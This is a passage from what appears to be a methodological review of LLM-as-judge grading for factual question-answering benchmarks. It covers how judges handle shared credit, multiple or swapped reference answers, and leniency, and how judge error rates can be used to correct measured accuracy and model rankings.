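Jackson and colleagues rule out most questions of this kind. AA-Omniscience questions must not depend on a particular source, except in fields such as law where the text itself is part of the subject. The rule sensibly excludes trivia about documents, such as a question they dropped about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. But it would also forbid naming a source in a question about a disputed credit, even though that wording gives the question a single correct answer. Developers with such a rule could add a second exception for disputed credits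 and use it only when specifying an event doesn't settle the answer.

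## How reliable are judges when several answers are valid?

Even a careful rule for shared credit produces wrong scores if the judge misapplies it. In most tests of judges, the human graders work from the same reference answer as the judge. If the reference answer is only "Jerry Siegel", and the judge and the human grader both reject "Joe Shuster", the test counts this as agreement. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge grades co-contributors correctly. Some studies also break down the judges' errors, which is more useful.

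### Incomplete answers

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues had eleven language models judge the answers that nine models gave to 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection taken from quiz websites. The judges, which included GPT-4 Turbo, are long out of date, but few later studies classify judges' mistakes in such detail.

The human graders had to reject underspecified answers, such as "December" when the reference answer was "December 20", and accept extra details that were true. Three graders matched the majority verdict on 98.5 percent of 1,200 answers, so people found the rules easy to apply.

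The team then labelled 900 answers from one small model by type of error. For each type, the table shows how many of the wrong answers two judges rejected. The examples come from a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

| Type of error | Example | Rejected by GPT-4 Turbo | Rejected by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
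| Too many entities | All five monarchs plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few entities | Three of the five plus James I | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Underspecified | "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers | 33.9% | 23.3% |

The judges rarely missed a wrong name but accepted most underspecified answers. Partial attributions are closest to the "too few entities" row, which is weak evidence because that category made up under 3 percent of the labelled answers, at most two dozen. The example also contains a false name, which gives the judge a second reason to reject it. A reply that names one of two creators and nobody else might be accepted more often.

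The judges may have been lenient partly because the main prompt left out the human graders' rule about underspecified answers. It only instructed them to decide whether the response was correct given the reference answers. Thakur and colleagues also tried longer prompts, including one close to a closed co-contributor instruction. That prompt allows for several correct answers, requires each answer in the reply to match at least one reference answer, and rules out matches that depend on world knowledge. With the longer prompts, the three best judges agreed with people slightly more often, while the weaker judges agreed less. But TriviaQA's reference lists mostly contain different names for the same thing, such as "Peter Blake" and "Sir Peter Blake", so the experiment hardly tested such an instruction on people who share a credit.

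To measure leniency, the team assumed that a judge applies the criteria correctly with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise guesses, accepting the answer with probability P<sub>+</sub>. The false acceptance rate is (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>, and the false rejection rate is (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>). Llama-3 70B had a P<sub>c</sub> of 0.87 and a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.90, so it accepted about 12 percent of wrong answers and rejected about 1 percent of right ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the estimates imply rates of about 9 and 4 percent.

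### Several reference answers

Listing the accepted creators solves the Superman problem only if judges can use the list. Badshah and Sajjad (2025) reported in *DAFE* that judges had trouble when a question had several reference answers, most of all on TriviaQA. Five models each answered 300 questions from each of five datasets, and five models judged the resulting 7,500 answers. Three graduate students also graded the answers and were told to accept any that fully agreed with at least one reference answer.

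The table compares the share of answers that people accepted with the lowest and highest shares accepted by the five judges. AmbigQA is Min and colleagues' collection of ambiguous questions, with a separate answer for each reading.

| Tested model | AmbigQA: people | AmbigQA: judges | TriviaQA: people | TriviaQA: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.3% | 62.3–93.3% | 94.3% | 81.7–94.0% |
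| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.0% | 63.0–66.0% | 94.7% | 84.7–90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.7% | 65.7–71.0% | 93.0% | 86.3–90.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.7% | 57.3–62.0% | 90.7% | 83.7–89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 46.3–53.3% | 83.7% | 78.0–85.0% |

On TriviaQA, 24 of the 25 judge scores were lower than the human score, as one would expect if judges failed to recognize valid answers. Agreement was also worse on TriviaQA than on AmbigQA. Excluding the DeepSeek answers, individual judges had kappas of 0.30 to 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.95 on AmbigQA.

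These figures don't show that the number of reference answers was the cause. Badshah and Sajjad based that explanation on a sample of each judge's errors and did not compare the same questions with one reference answer and with several. If several valid answers were enough to confuse a judge, AmbigQA should have been at least as hard as TriviaQA. Kappa also falls sharply when nearly all the answers are right, as they were on TriviaQA. The judges' scores averaged 4.4 points below people's on TriviaQA and 2.9 points below on AmbigQA, and some of that difference probably arises because TriviaQA had more right answers to reject.

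The DeepSeek answers to AmbigQA are the most worrying case. One judge accepted 62.3 percent of them and another 93.3 percent, although people agreed with one another almost perfectly. Badshah and Sajjad found no strong explanation. They propose having two judges grade every answer and a third break ties, which raised kappa on these answers from 0.47 to 0.77.

The order of the reference answers can also affect a judge's verdict. Thakur and colleagues gave judges the same list in three orders and found that some judges were more likely to accept a reply if the matching entry came early. Llama-2 7B changed its verdict on "Granite City", a nickname for Aberdeen, when the order changed. Larger judges were mostly consistent. With a weak judge, listing Siegel before Shuster could favour models that answer "Siegel", even if both names count as fully correct.

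A judge's leniency can also vary between studies. In the 2024 study, Mistral 7B scored all nine models 5 to 18 points higher than people did on TriviaQA. A slightly newer version of Mistral 7B scored four of Badshah and Sajjad's five models 5 to 10 points lower than people did on the same dataset. The prompts and the answers differed, so a judge's error rates in one study are a poor guide to its error rates in another.

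### A judge with more than 99 percent accuracy

A small judge can do very well if the task is narrow enough. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied whether models know more facts than they express. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and needed to grade them with little compute. Their judge, Qwen2.5 14B, can run on a single graphics card.

Simple prompts worked poorly, even when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the team wrote the judge a short decision procedure for each type of question. For questions about marriage, the judge first checks that the reference answer is a person, then that the reply is too. If both refer to the same person, the reply is correct. Otherwise, the judge checks again that they are different people before rejecting the reply, and reports an error if it can't confirm this.

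The team checked by hand the judge's verdicts on 1,080 answers that did not exactly match the reference answer. The judge had accepted half of these answers and rejected the other half. After weighting the results to reflect all the sampled answers, the team estimated the judge's accuracy at 99.8 to 100 percent, depending on the type of question.

But wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a judge that rejected everything would have been about 98 percent accurate. Exact string matching was 98.1 to 99.4 percent accurate but found only 19 to 40 percent of the right answers. The judge missed no right answers in the sample, which is more impressive than its accuracy. Its weakest result was on questions about manufacturers, where about 9 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

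Much of this success comes from the choice of questions. Gekhman and colleagues started with 24 types of question and kept four, which ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They required each type to have a single, specific answer, so they classed "Who founded [X]?" and "Who was [X] created by?" as not well defined. They also dropped every question with more than one reference answer.

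Some questions with several true answers probably remained, since books have co-authors and people remarry. If the database listed only one author of a jointly written book, the judge's procedure would reject the other author as a different person. Human graders would not have caught this error, because they compared each reply with the reference answer. The study shows that a step-by-step procedure can make a small judge very accurate at deciding whether two names refer to the same person, but it does not show that the judge could recognize a different correct answer, such as a co-founder missing from the reference.

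### Judges that overrule the reference answer

Judges sometimes reject replies that match the reference answer. In Badshah and Sajjad's study, one question was which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles, and the reference answer and the reply were both Hermann Müller. Mistral 7B marked the reply wrong on the grounds that Müller was chancellor and Gustav Stresemann had signed. Müller did become chancellor, but only after signing the treaty as foreign minister.

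In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers with false ones to test whether judges would still follow them. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and 452 from a fourth. One of the three, NQ-Open, consists of questions people typed into Google.

They made the false reference answers in two main ways. In a random swap, they replaced the original answer with another answer of the same kind from the same dataset. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced the footballer Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a wrong answer that could have been right, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges accepted it as the correct answer.

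GPT-4o then wrote two replies to each question, one giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer. The judge graded each reply against both the original and the swapped reference answer, for four pairings per question. It used the SimpleQA grading prompt and was supposed to accept a reply only when it matched the reference answer, whether or not the reference was true. The table shows how often two judges gave the intended verdict on NQ-Open with random swaps.

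| Reference answer | Reply | Intended verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Correct | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| Original | Swapped | Incorrect | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Swapped | Original | Incorrect | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Swapped | Swapped | Correct | 26.8% | 98.7% |

The average of the first two rows is the judge's score with original reference answers, and the average of the last two is its score with swapped ones. Swapping the references lowered GPT-4o's score by 37.3 points and GPT-5's by 2.8. Almost all of GPT-4o's loss comes from the last row, where it rejected about three in four replies that gave exactly the reference answer it was given. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o lost 13.0 points and GPT-5 lost 1.2.

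Two further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge was the cause. The first took questions where a judge's answer differed from the reference answer and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss almost disappeared, so the judges could do the task when the reference matched their own answer. In the second, judges resisted a false answer more if it named someone famous, such as Elizabeth II, than if it named someone obscure.

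Larger models were not reliably better, but models trained to reason before answering often were. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B lost 7.2 points, while the ordinary version lost 28.9. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both well behind the best current models. GPT-5's result is a reason to expect newer judges to follow their reference answers closely, but people using a benchmark with an older judge can't assume the same.

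The team also tried to fix GPT-4o's behaviour by changing the prompt. The table gives its loss in points on NQ-Open.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SimpleQA prompt | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference answer | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Examples with swapped answers | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several attempts | 42.7 | 7.1 |

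A direct instruction reduced the loss, but more than half of it remained with random swaps. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss with plausible swaps but increased it with random ones, apparently because it made GPT-4o more likely to reject an absurd reference answer. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the swapped reference was Bing Russell, an actor. GPT-4o rejected this reference in favor of Shere Khan and therefore marked the reply that matched the reference as incorrect. On PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, reasoning reduced the loss even with random swaps, from 27.1 to 15.7 points.

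### What the swaps imply for a missing co-contributor

In all four pairings, whenever the reference answer and the reply differ, at least one of them is false, because every swapped answer is false. In the Superman case, "Jerry Siegel" and "Joe Shuster" are both true, so a judge with correct information about Superman's history has no reason to treat either name as false. The experiment can't show how a judge would grade that case.

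The closest pairing is a swapped reference answer with the original reply, where the reply is true but missing from the reference. Accepting such a reply counts as an error in the study, but it is what anyone worried about false rejections of co-contributors would want. The next table shows how often five judges accepted these replies on NQ-Open with plausible swaps. The last column shows how often they accepted a false reply when the reference answer was true.

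| Judge | Accepted a true reply against a false reference | Accepted a false reply against a true reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 12.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.6% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.4% | 36.1% |

Under the standard prompt, the two OpenAI judges almost never accepted a true reply that the reference answer left out. They would probably also reject "Joe Shuster", perhaps even more often, since nothing in the reference answer would suggest that another answer is valid. The judges that accepted more of the true replies also accepted more of the false ones, and the other eight judges show much the same pattern. Switching to a more lenient judge is therefore a bad way to get replies that name a co-contributor accepted.

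A prompt could openly tell the judge to use its own knowledge alongside the reference answer, so that it accepts true replies the reference omits without also accepting false ones. There is some reason to think this would work. All thirteen judges accepted true replies more often than false ones, even though nobody had asked them to use their own knowledge. GPT-5 also stuck to the reference answer when the prompt required it, so it might be equally good at following an instruction to look beyond it. But none of these studies tested such an instruction, and it could also make a judge more willing to overrule a correct reference answer.

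On the fake-barns question, for example, a judge that wrongly credits Alvin Goldman might accept "Goldman" and reject "Carl Ginet", the reference answer. The instruction should therefore state that the judge may use its own knowledge to accept names missing from the reference answer, but never to reject any name in it. GPT-4o's results suggest that an older judge would not always follow this instruction.

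Even a low rate of new false acceptances could matter, because wrong replies usually far outnumber replies that name an unlisted co-contributor. Suppose 20 replies on a benchmark name an unlisted co-contributor and 360 name someone who had no part in the work. If an open instruction leads the judge to accept 18 of the 20 and 5 percent of the 360, it adds 18 correct verdicts and 18 wrong ones.

A closed list avoids most of these problems. "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster" matches the answer a capable judge would give without a reference, and judges followed reference answers well when the two matched. Judges are also good at spotting names, as shown by the two models that coded answers about disputed inventions and agreed almost perfectly. A closed list can still fail when the correct answer is less well known than a wrong one, because a judge that wrongly credits Goldman may reject "Ginet" even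 if it is on the list.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Chae and colleagues' study of South Korean fire-safety rules provides real figures for correcting a judge's score. GPT-4o judged its own answers to questions that the public had sent to the government, using the fire agency's official replies as reference answers. Two of the researchers graded the same answers with the relevant laws in front of them, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). The table gives percentages of all answers.

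| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge rejects | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 1 minus the false rejection rate, here 61.2/72.0 = 0.850, and specificity is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, here 27.1/28.0 = 0.968. Solving the earlier equation for true accuracy gives:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

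For the fire-safety answers, this is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589/0.818 = 0.72. The result matches the human figure exactly because the error rates come from the same answers. The correction is useful when evaluators grade a sample by hand and apply its error rates to a much larger set that only the judge has graded.

The denominator is P<sub>c</sub> from the leniency model. When it is close to 1, the correction is small and stable. Gemma 2B, the weakest judge in the 2024 study, had a P<sub>c</sub> of 0.38, so dividing by it would multiply any sampling error in the measured score by about 2.6. Errors in the estimated rates would add to the uncertainty.

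Applying a judge's error rates on one model's answers to another model is riskier. Chae and colleagues used the same judge to grade Exaone 3.5 7.8B, a Korean model, which scored 47.3 percent when given the relevant laws. The correction would raise this to 53.9 percent. But the researchers had checked the judge only on GPT-4o's answers, and many of the answers it wrongly rejected were more detailed than the official one. If Exaone's answers were shorter, the judge might have wrongly rejected fewer of them.

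Correcting a score with the wrong error rates can be worse than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose a second model also has a true accuracy of 72 percent, but its answers are short and the judge wrongly rejects only 5 percent of the right ones. If the judge still wrongly accepts 3.2 percent of the wrong ones, the model's measured accuracy is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.032 = 0.693, which is less than 3 points too low. Correcting it with the first model's rates gives (0.693 − 0.032)/0.818 = 0.81, which is 9 points too high.

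In practice, a judge's error rates do seem to depend on which model's answers it is grading. In the 2024 trivia study, people accepted 56.0 percent of the answers from the chat version of Llama-2 7B and 56.5 percent from the chat version of Llama-2 13B. If a judge's error rates had been the same for both models, its scores for them should have been nearly equal too. But as a judge, Llama-3 70B accepted 57.0 percent of the 7B model's answers and 64.0 percent of the 13B model's, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 54.5 and 59.0 percent. The judges may have treated the two models differently because their answers differed in style. The 7B model gave a bare answer that exactly matched the reference 24 percent of the time, while the 13B model almost never did.

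Shared credit adds to such differences when one model answers "Siegel" and another "Shuster", as in the earlier example. An average false rejection rate would then correct too little for a model that tends to give the unlisted name and too much for one that gives the listed name. If the human graders also accept only "Jerry Siegel", the rejection of "Joe Shuster" counts as correct in the table of errors, so the correction leaves that false rejection in the score.

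## How much does measured accuracy change when more answers are accepted?

No published study appears to have graded the same answers both with and without a co-contributor instruction. Estimates of how much the instruction would change a score therefore have to come from studies that changed something else, such as the matching method or the list of accepted answers.

*PEDANTS* comes close to testing this. It includes a rule for correct responses that are missing from the reference list, but it compares whole grading methods rather than individual rules, and this rule isn't among the five features that most influence its classifier. One example is a *Jeopardy!* question about a capital on which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote an entry. The reference answer was Moscow, but the show's panel accepted a contestant's answer of Saint Petersburg because Russia's capital moved during Kropotkin's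 lifetime. Every automatic method in the study, including GPT-4 as judge, disagreed with the panel.

### Replacing string matching

The largest published changes in accuracy come from replacing string matching. Kamalloo and colleagues scored twelve systems on 301 questions by exact matching, then had people grade the same answers. Average accuracy was 24 points higher with human graders and 21 points higher with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the judge. The table shows four of the systems, the last two of which look up passages in Wikipedia before answering.

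| System | Exact match | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in its prompt | 12.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

Most of InstructGPT's increase came from the form of its answers, not from questions having several valid answers. Without examples, it wrote full sentences, which almost never match an entry on a reference list. The ten systems that used Wikipedia gave shorter answers, and human grading raised their scores by 13 to 22 points. The model judge also wrongly accepted 30 long answers from InstructGPT that people had rejected for unsupported claims, which added about 10 points to that system's score.

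The judge also helped least on list-style questions, the category closest to having several valid answers. Of the answers that people had accepted and exact matching had rejected, it accepted about 70 percent overall but only about half for list-style questions.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, found smaller gaps. They graded five systems on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. Human scores were 9.7 to 17.0 points higher than string-matching scores on Natural Questions and 7.4 to 8.1 points higher on TriviaQA. Their string matching was more lenient because, for four of the five systems, it accepted any reply that contained a reference answer.

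The two studies also gave people different grading tasks. Kamalloo and colleagues' graders didn't know which answers came from the reference list, and they could search the web. They would presumably have accepted "Joe Shuster" as the creator of Superman when the list had only "Jerry Siegel". Wang and colleagues' graders followed the reference answer even in some cases where it was wrong, so they would probably have rejected it. The 24-point average may therefore include a few answers that name a co-contributor, but the smaller gaps probably include almost none.

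### Longer lists of accepted answers

Adding other names to the reference lists has changed measured accuracy modestly. *What's in a Name?* added aliases from databases and graded the same predictions against the original and expanded lists.

| Dataset | Answers per question, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.0 | 14.0 | 49.9% | 54.7% |
| Natural Questions | 1.7 | 13.0 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
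| SQuAD | 1.0 | 5.6 | 18.9% | 19.6% |

The lists for Natural Questions grew more than sevenfold, but measured accuracy rose by 1.5 points because the model never gave most of the added names. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose by 4.8 points with aliases from Wikipedia and by 2.4 with aliases from the database Freebase. The study checked 150 of the changed grades and found that 145 were correct. But aliases are other names for the same person or thing, so they wouldn't add Shuster to a list that has only Siegel.

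When a language model writes longer lists of accepted answers, the gains in measured accuracy are larger but less trustworthy. In *Return of EM*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried this on Wang and colleagues' answers. One version of their prompt asked an OpenAI model for other correct forms of each reference answer. Another added examples suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a person. A program then accepted any reply that contained a listed form.

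They report each method's scores and how often its verdicts matched human ones, which is enough to work out how many answers it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected. The two error rates add up to the disagreement rate, and the wrong acceptance rate minus the wrong rejection rate equals the method's score minus the human score. With the list written without examples, verdicts differed from human ones on 18.0 percent of answers, and the score was 1.2 points higher than the human score. The method therefore wrongly accepted (18.0 + 1.2)/2 = 9.6 percent of answers and wrongly rejected (18.0 − 1.2)/2 = 8.4 percent. The table gives both error rates for each method on Natural Questions, as percentages of all answers, averaged over the five systems.

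| Grading method | Score | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 59.2 | 14.9 | 0.9 | 84.1 |
| Freebase aliases | 61.5 | 13.4 | 1.7 | 85.0 |
| Model-written list, no examples | 74.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 82.0 |
| Model-written list, with examples | 71.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 87.9 |
| OpenAI model as judge | 81.1 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 88.1 |
| People | 73.2 | – | – | – |

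The list written without examples gives the average score closest to the human one, so a developer who saw only the scores would have chosen it, but its grades match human grades least often. It raised the score by 15.2 points over the original list, and more than half of that increase came from accepting wrong answers. For the list written with examples, wrong answers accounted for about a third of the increase.

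Lee and colleagues examined 50 answers that the program graded wrongly because of the better list, and most of the errors involved dates. For example, when the reference answer was September 19, 2017, the model added "2017" to the list, and the program then accepted "September 5, 2017". Names of people are less prone to this fault, but a model that extends a list from memory could well add Alvin Goldman beside Carl Ginet for the fake-barns question.

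The score in the judge's row also depends on which model is the judge. Lee and colleagues' judge gave Microsoft's Bing Chat 87.2 percent on these questions. Wang and colleagues graded the same answers with another OpenAI model from the same period and got 54.1 percent, while people gave them 79.9 percent. Changing the judge can move a score by 33 points, far more than any plausible effect of shared credit, so a test of an instruction has to use the same judge throughout.

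### A wider rule with the same judge

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers to 1,832 questions from the AmbigQA dataset in two ways. The first compared each answer with the reference for one randomly chosen reading of the question. The second accepted an answer that was right under any reading. Only 58.5 percent of the questions were ambiguous, so the last column divides the gain in accuracy by 0.585 to give the effect on those questions alone.

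| Tested model | One reading | Any reading | Gain (points) | Gain on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 75.6% | 16.5 | 28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 52.4% | 12.3 | 21 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 44.8% | 10.9 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 43.2% | 10.1 | 17 |

This is probably the best available analogue to a co-contributor instruction, but the extra answers belong to different readings of a question. For example, the female singer on *Gimme Shelter* is Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. The judge was also given every accepted answer, as with a closed instruction. The dataset was designed to contain ambiguous questions, and these had three readings on average, so a benchmark that screens for single answers would show a far smaller effect.

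The strongest model's accuracy rose the most. Accepting another answer raises a model's score only if the model gives that answer, and weak models mostly give answers that are wrong under every reading of the question.

#### SimpleQA Verified, step by step

Haas and colleagues report Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each step in turning SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified. SimpleQA's F1 combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F1 is almost the same as its plain accuracy.

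| Stage | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Near-duplicates removed, by meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Near-duplicates removed, by shared words | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Sources that restrict AI crawlers removed | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Topics and answer types balanced | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Ambiguous or conflicting non-numeric questions removed | 1,117 | 56.1 |
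| Conflicting numeric questions removed | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Numeric references rewritten as ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Rewriting the numeric references is the only change that allows more answers while keeping the same questions. It raised measured accuracy by 1.9 points, or about 20 of the 1,073 questions. Haas and colleagues classified 96 numeric answers as qualifying for a margin of error, so if the whole gain came from those, roughly a fifth of them changed from wrong to right. The team changed the references and the matching note in the grading prompt together, so the gain can't be divided between them. The gain is also specific to a closed rule, with the limits written into each reference answer.

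Removing ambiguous non-numeric questions produced a similar gain, from 54.0 to 56.1, without changing the grading rule. If F1 is treated as accuracy, Gemini had about 658 correct answers before this step and 627 after it, so it got only about 31 of the 101 removed questions right. This estimate is rough because the team also corrected some reference answers at this step. If the team had kept the removed questions and all 70 failures were true answers that the reference left out, accepting them would have added 5.7 points. The real figure must be lower, since some of the 70 answers were surely wrong.

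The published scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified differ by only half a point, because the last step in making SimpleQA Verified removed questions that leading models found easy. This lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and offset earlier gains, so comparing only the published scores would make grading seem to have had little effect.

#### Single lines and single words

One line in a grading prompt can measurably change accuracy on the questions it covers. *WorldDB* (2026), a paper about a memory system for AI agents, used a test in which some reference answers state that there isn't enough information to answer. With early versions of its prompt, the judge marked "I don't know" wrong on these questions, which lowered accuracy by about 3 points in one category. The effect on the whole test would have been smaller. Similarly, in a benchmark that is mostly about dates and places, a line about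 co-contributors would change the overall score less than the score on the questions it covers.

Telling a judge to be generous in general is a cruder way to accept more answers. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of computer-science exams, Qwen3-Coder-Next's marks were on average 8.1 points too low when it was prompted to be strict and 7.1 points too high when it was prompted to be lenient. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave marks 3.4 points too low when told to be "strict" but 2.1 points too high when told to be "rigorous", a difference that would be hard to predict from the meanings of the words.

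Prompt length also matters. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs with accuracies from 92.7 to 98.3 percent. Yet the judges' leniency rate was 81.3 percent with a basic prompt and 52.4 percent with a long one containing examples. A co-contributor instruction also lengthens the prompt, so it could make the judge accept "Joe Shuster" but become stricter about other answers. The total score would then understate the effect of accepting co-contributors. A careful test would include a third prompt with a neutral passage as long as the instruction.

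### What a co-contributor instruction would add

An instruction can change a score in three ways, so the change in accuracy is:

(co-contributors newly accepted + wrong answers newly accepted − right answers newly rejected) / number of questions

An invented benchmark has 1,000 questions. In 100 of them, several people share the credit but the reference answer names only one. The model gives that name in 45 cases, another true contributor in 20 and a wrong name in 35. It answers 400 of the other 900 questions correctly. The example assumes that the judge makes no mistakes under the strict rule and that the instruction never makes it reject a right answer. With the instruction, the judge accepts all 20 co-contributors, but also 10 percent of the wrong names on the shared-credit questions and 2 percent of the wrong answers elsewhere.

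| Replies | Number | Accepted under the strict rule | With perfect use of the instruction | With an imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit: name in the reference | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Shared credit: another true contributor | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Shared credit: wrong name | 35 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Other questions: right | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Other questions: wrong | 500 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
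| Accuracy | | 44.5% | 46.5% | 47.85% |

With the imperfect judge, the instruction raises the score by 3.35 points. Correct answers that strict grading had rejected account for 2 points, and wrong answers accepted by mistake account for the other 1.35, or 40 percent of the gain. The new score is therefore 1.35 points too high, slightly closer to the truth than the strict score, which was 2 points too low. If the judge wrongly accepted 3.3 percent of the other wrong answers instead of 2 percent, the new score would be about 2 points too high, and so no more accurate than the strict one.

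Nearly three quarters of the false acceptances come from questions without shared credit. A judge instructed about unlisted contributors may look for them in every question, and these questions also have many more wrong answers than the shared-credit ones. Applying the instruction only to the 100 questions that need it would give a measured accuracy of 46.85 percent, with an error of 0.35 points.

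The result depends heavily on how common shared credit is. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 questions have it, with everything else in proportion. With the instruction, the grader then accepts 4 more right answers and about 12 more wrong ones, so about three quarters of the gain in measured accuracy comes from wrong answers.

There is little evidence on the true share. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one author checked 100 TriviaQA questions and found 5 whose reference answers left out an acceptable answer. That count covers every kind of omission, not just co-contributors, and the sample is small. Haas and colleagues note that 24.1 percent of SimpleQA questions ask for a person's name. Most of those presumably concern one person, since the question writers had to avoid questions with several answers. Ten percent is therefore too high for a general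 benchmark, though it could be too low for one about inventions or company founders.

### When the ranking changes

Accepting more answers can change how models rank if some gain more measured accuracy than others. When Wang and colleagues switched from string matching to human grading on TriviaQA, the five systems gained nearly equal amounts and their order didn't change. On Natural Questions, the same switch raised ChatGPT-3.5 by 15.1 points and an older search-based system by 9.7, so the older system went from 1.3 points ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.1 points behind.

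*PEDANTS* uses pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of all pairs of systems that a grading method puts in the same order as people do. On Natural Questions, string matching correctly ordered nine of the ten pairs formed by five systems. Wang and colleagues' judge correctly ordered four, and it ranked Bing Chat last when people ranked it first.

A rule about shared credit could reorder models that know the same amount but prefer different names. Suppose model A scores 45.0 percent under the strict rule, half a point more than the model in the 1,000-question example, B. A usually gives the name listed in the reference answer and names an unlisted contributor only 5 times, against 20 for B. If the grader applies the shared-credit rule perfectly, A rises to 45.5 percent and B to 46.5. The order reverses whenever B's advantage in recovered answers (here 15) is larger than A's original lead (here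 5). Shared credit alone is unlikely to reorder models that are ten points apart.

False acceptances can also favour models that guess more, because a judge can't wrongly accept an answer that a model never gave. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o answered almost every question and got 62.6 percent of all questions wrong. Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third and got 16.3 percent of all questions wrong. If a looser prompt led the judge to accept 2 percent of each model's wrong answers, GPT-4o would gain 1.3 percentage points and Claude Opus 4 only 0.3.

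Larger changes to the grading rule have changed model rankings. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) graded twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth under a strict, format-sensitive rule and first under a judge's verdicts, with a gain of 18.7 points. But in a check of 28 items from a pilot with Gemini, all of the judge's errors favoured the model, so part of the gain may come from grading errors.

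*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested two models on finding answers that relied on clauses no longer in force. When a finding had to name the replaced clause and give the right reason, Qwen2.5 14B caught 33 percent of the faults and Gemma caught 24 percent. When any finding counted, Gemma caught 76 percent and Qwen 62 percent. The models also flagged a large share of the answers that had no fault, so Gemma's higher score under the looser rule came partly from objecting often. The strict rule wasn't easy to apply, since a person and the scoring program agreed on only 35 of 50 replies.

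### Testing the difference between two prompts

To measure the effect of a co-contributor instruction, a developer can have the same judge grade one set of answers twice, with and without the instruction. Each answer then has a pair of verdicts. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ.

Let b be the number of answers the judge accepts only with the instruction, and c the number it accepts only without the instruction. If the instruction made no difference on average, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction. The test statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), would then exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time.

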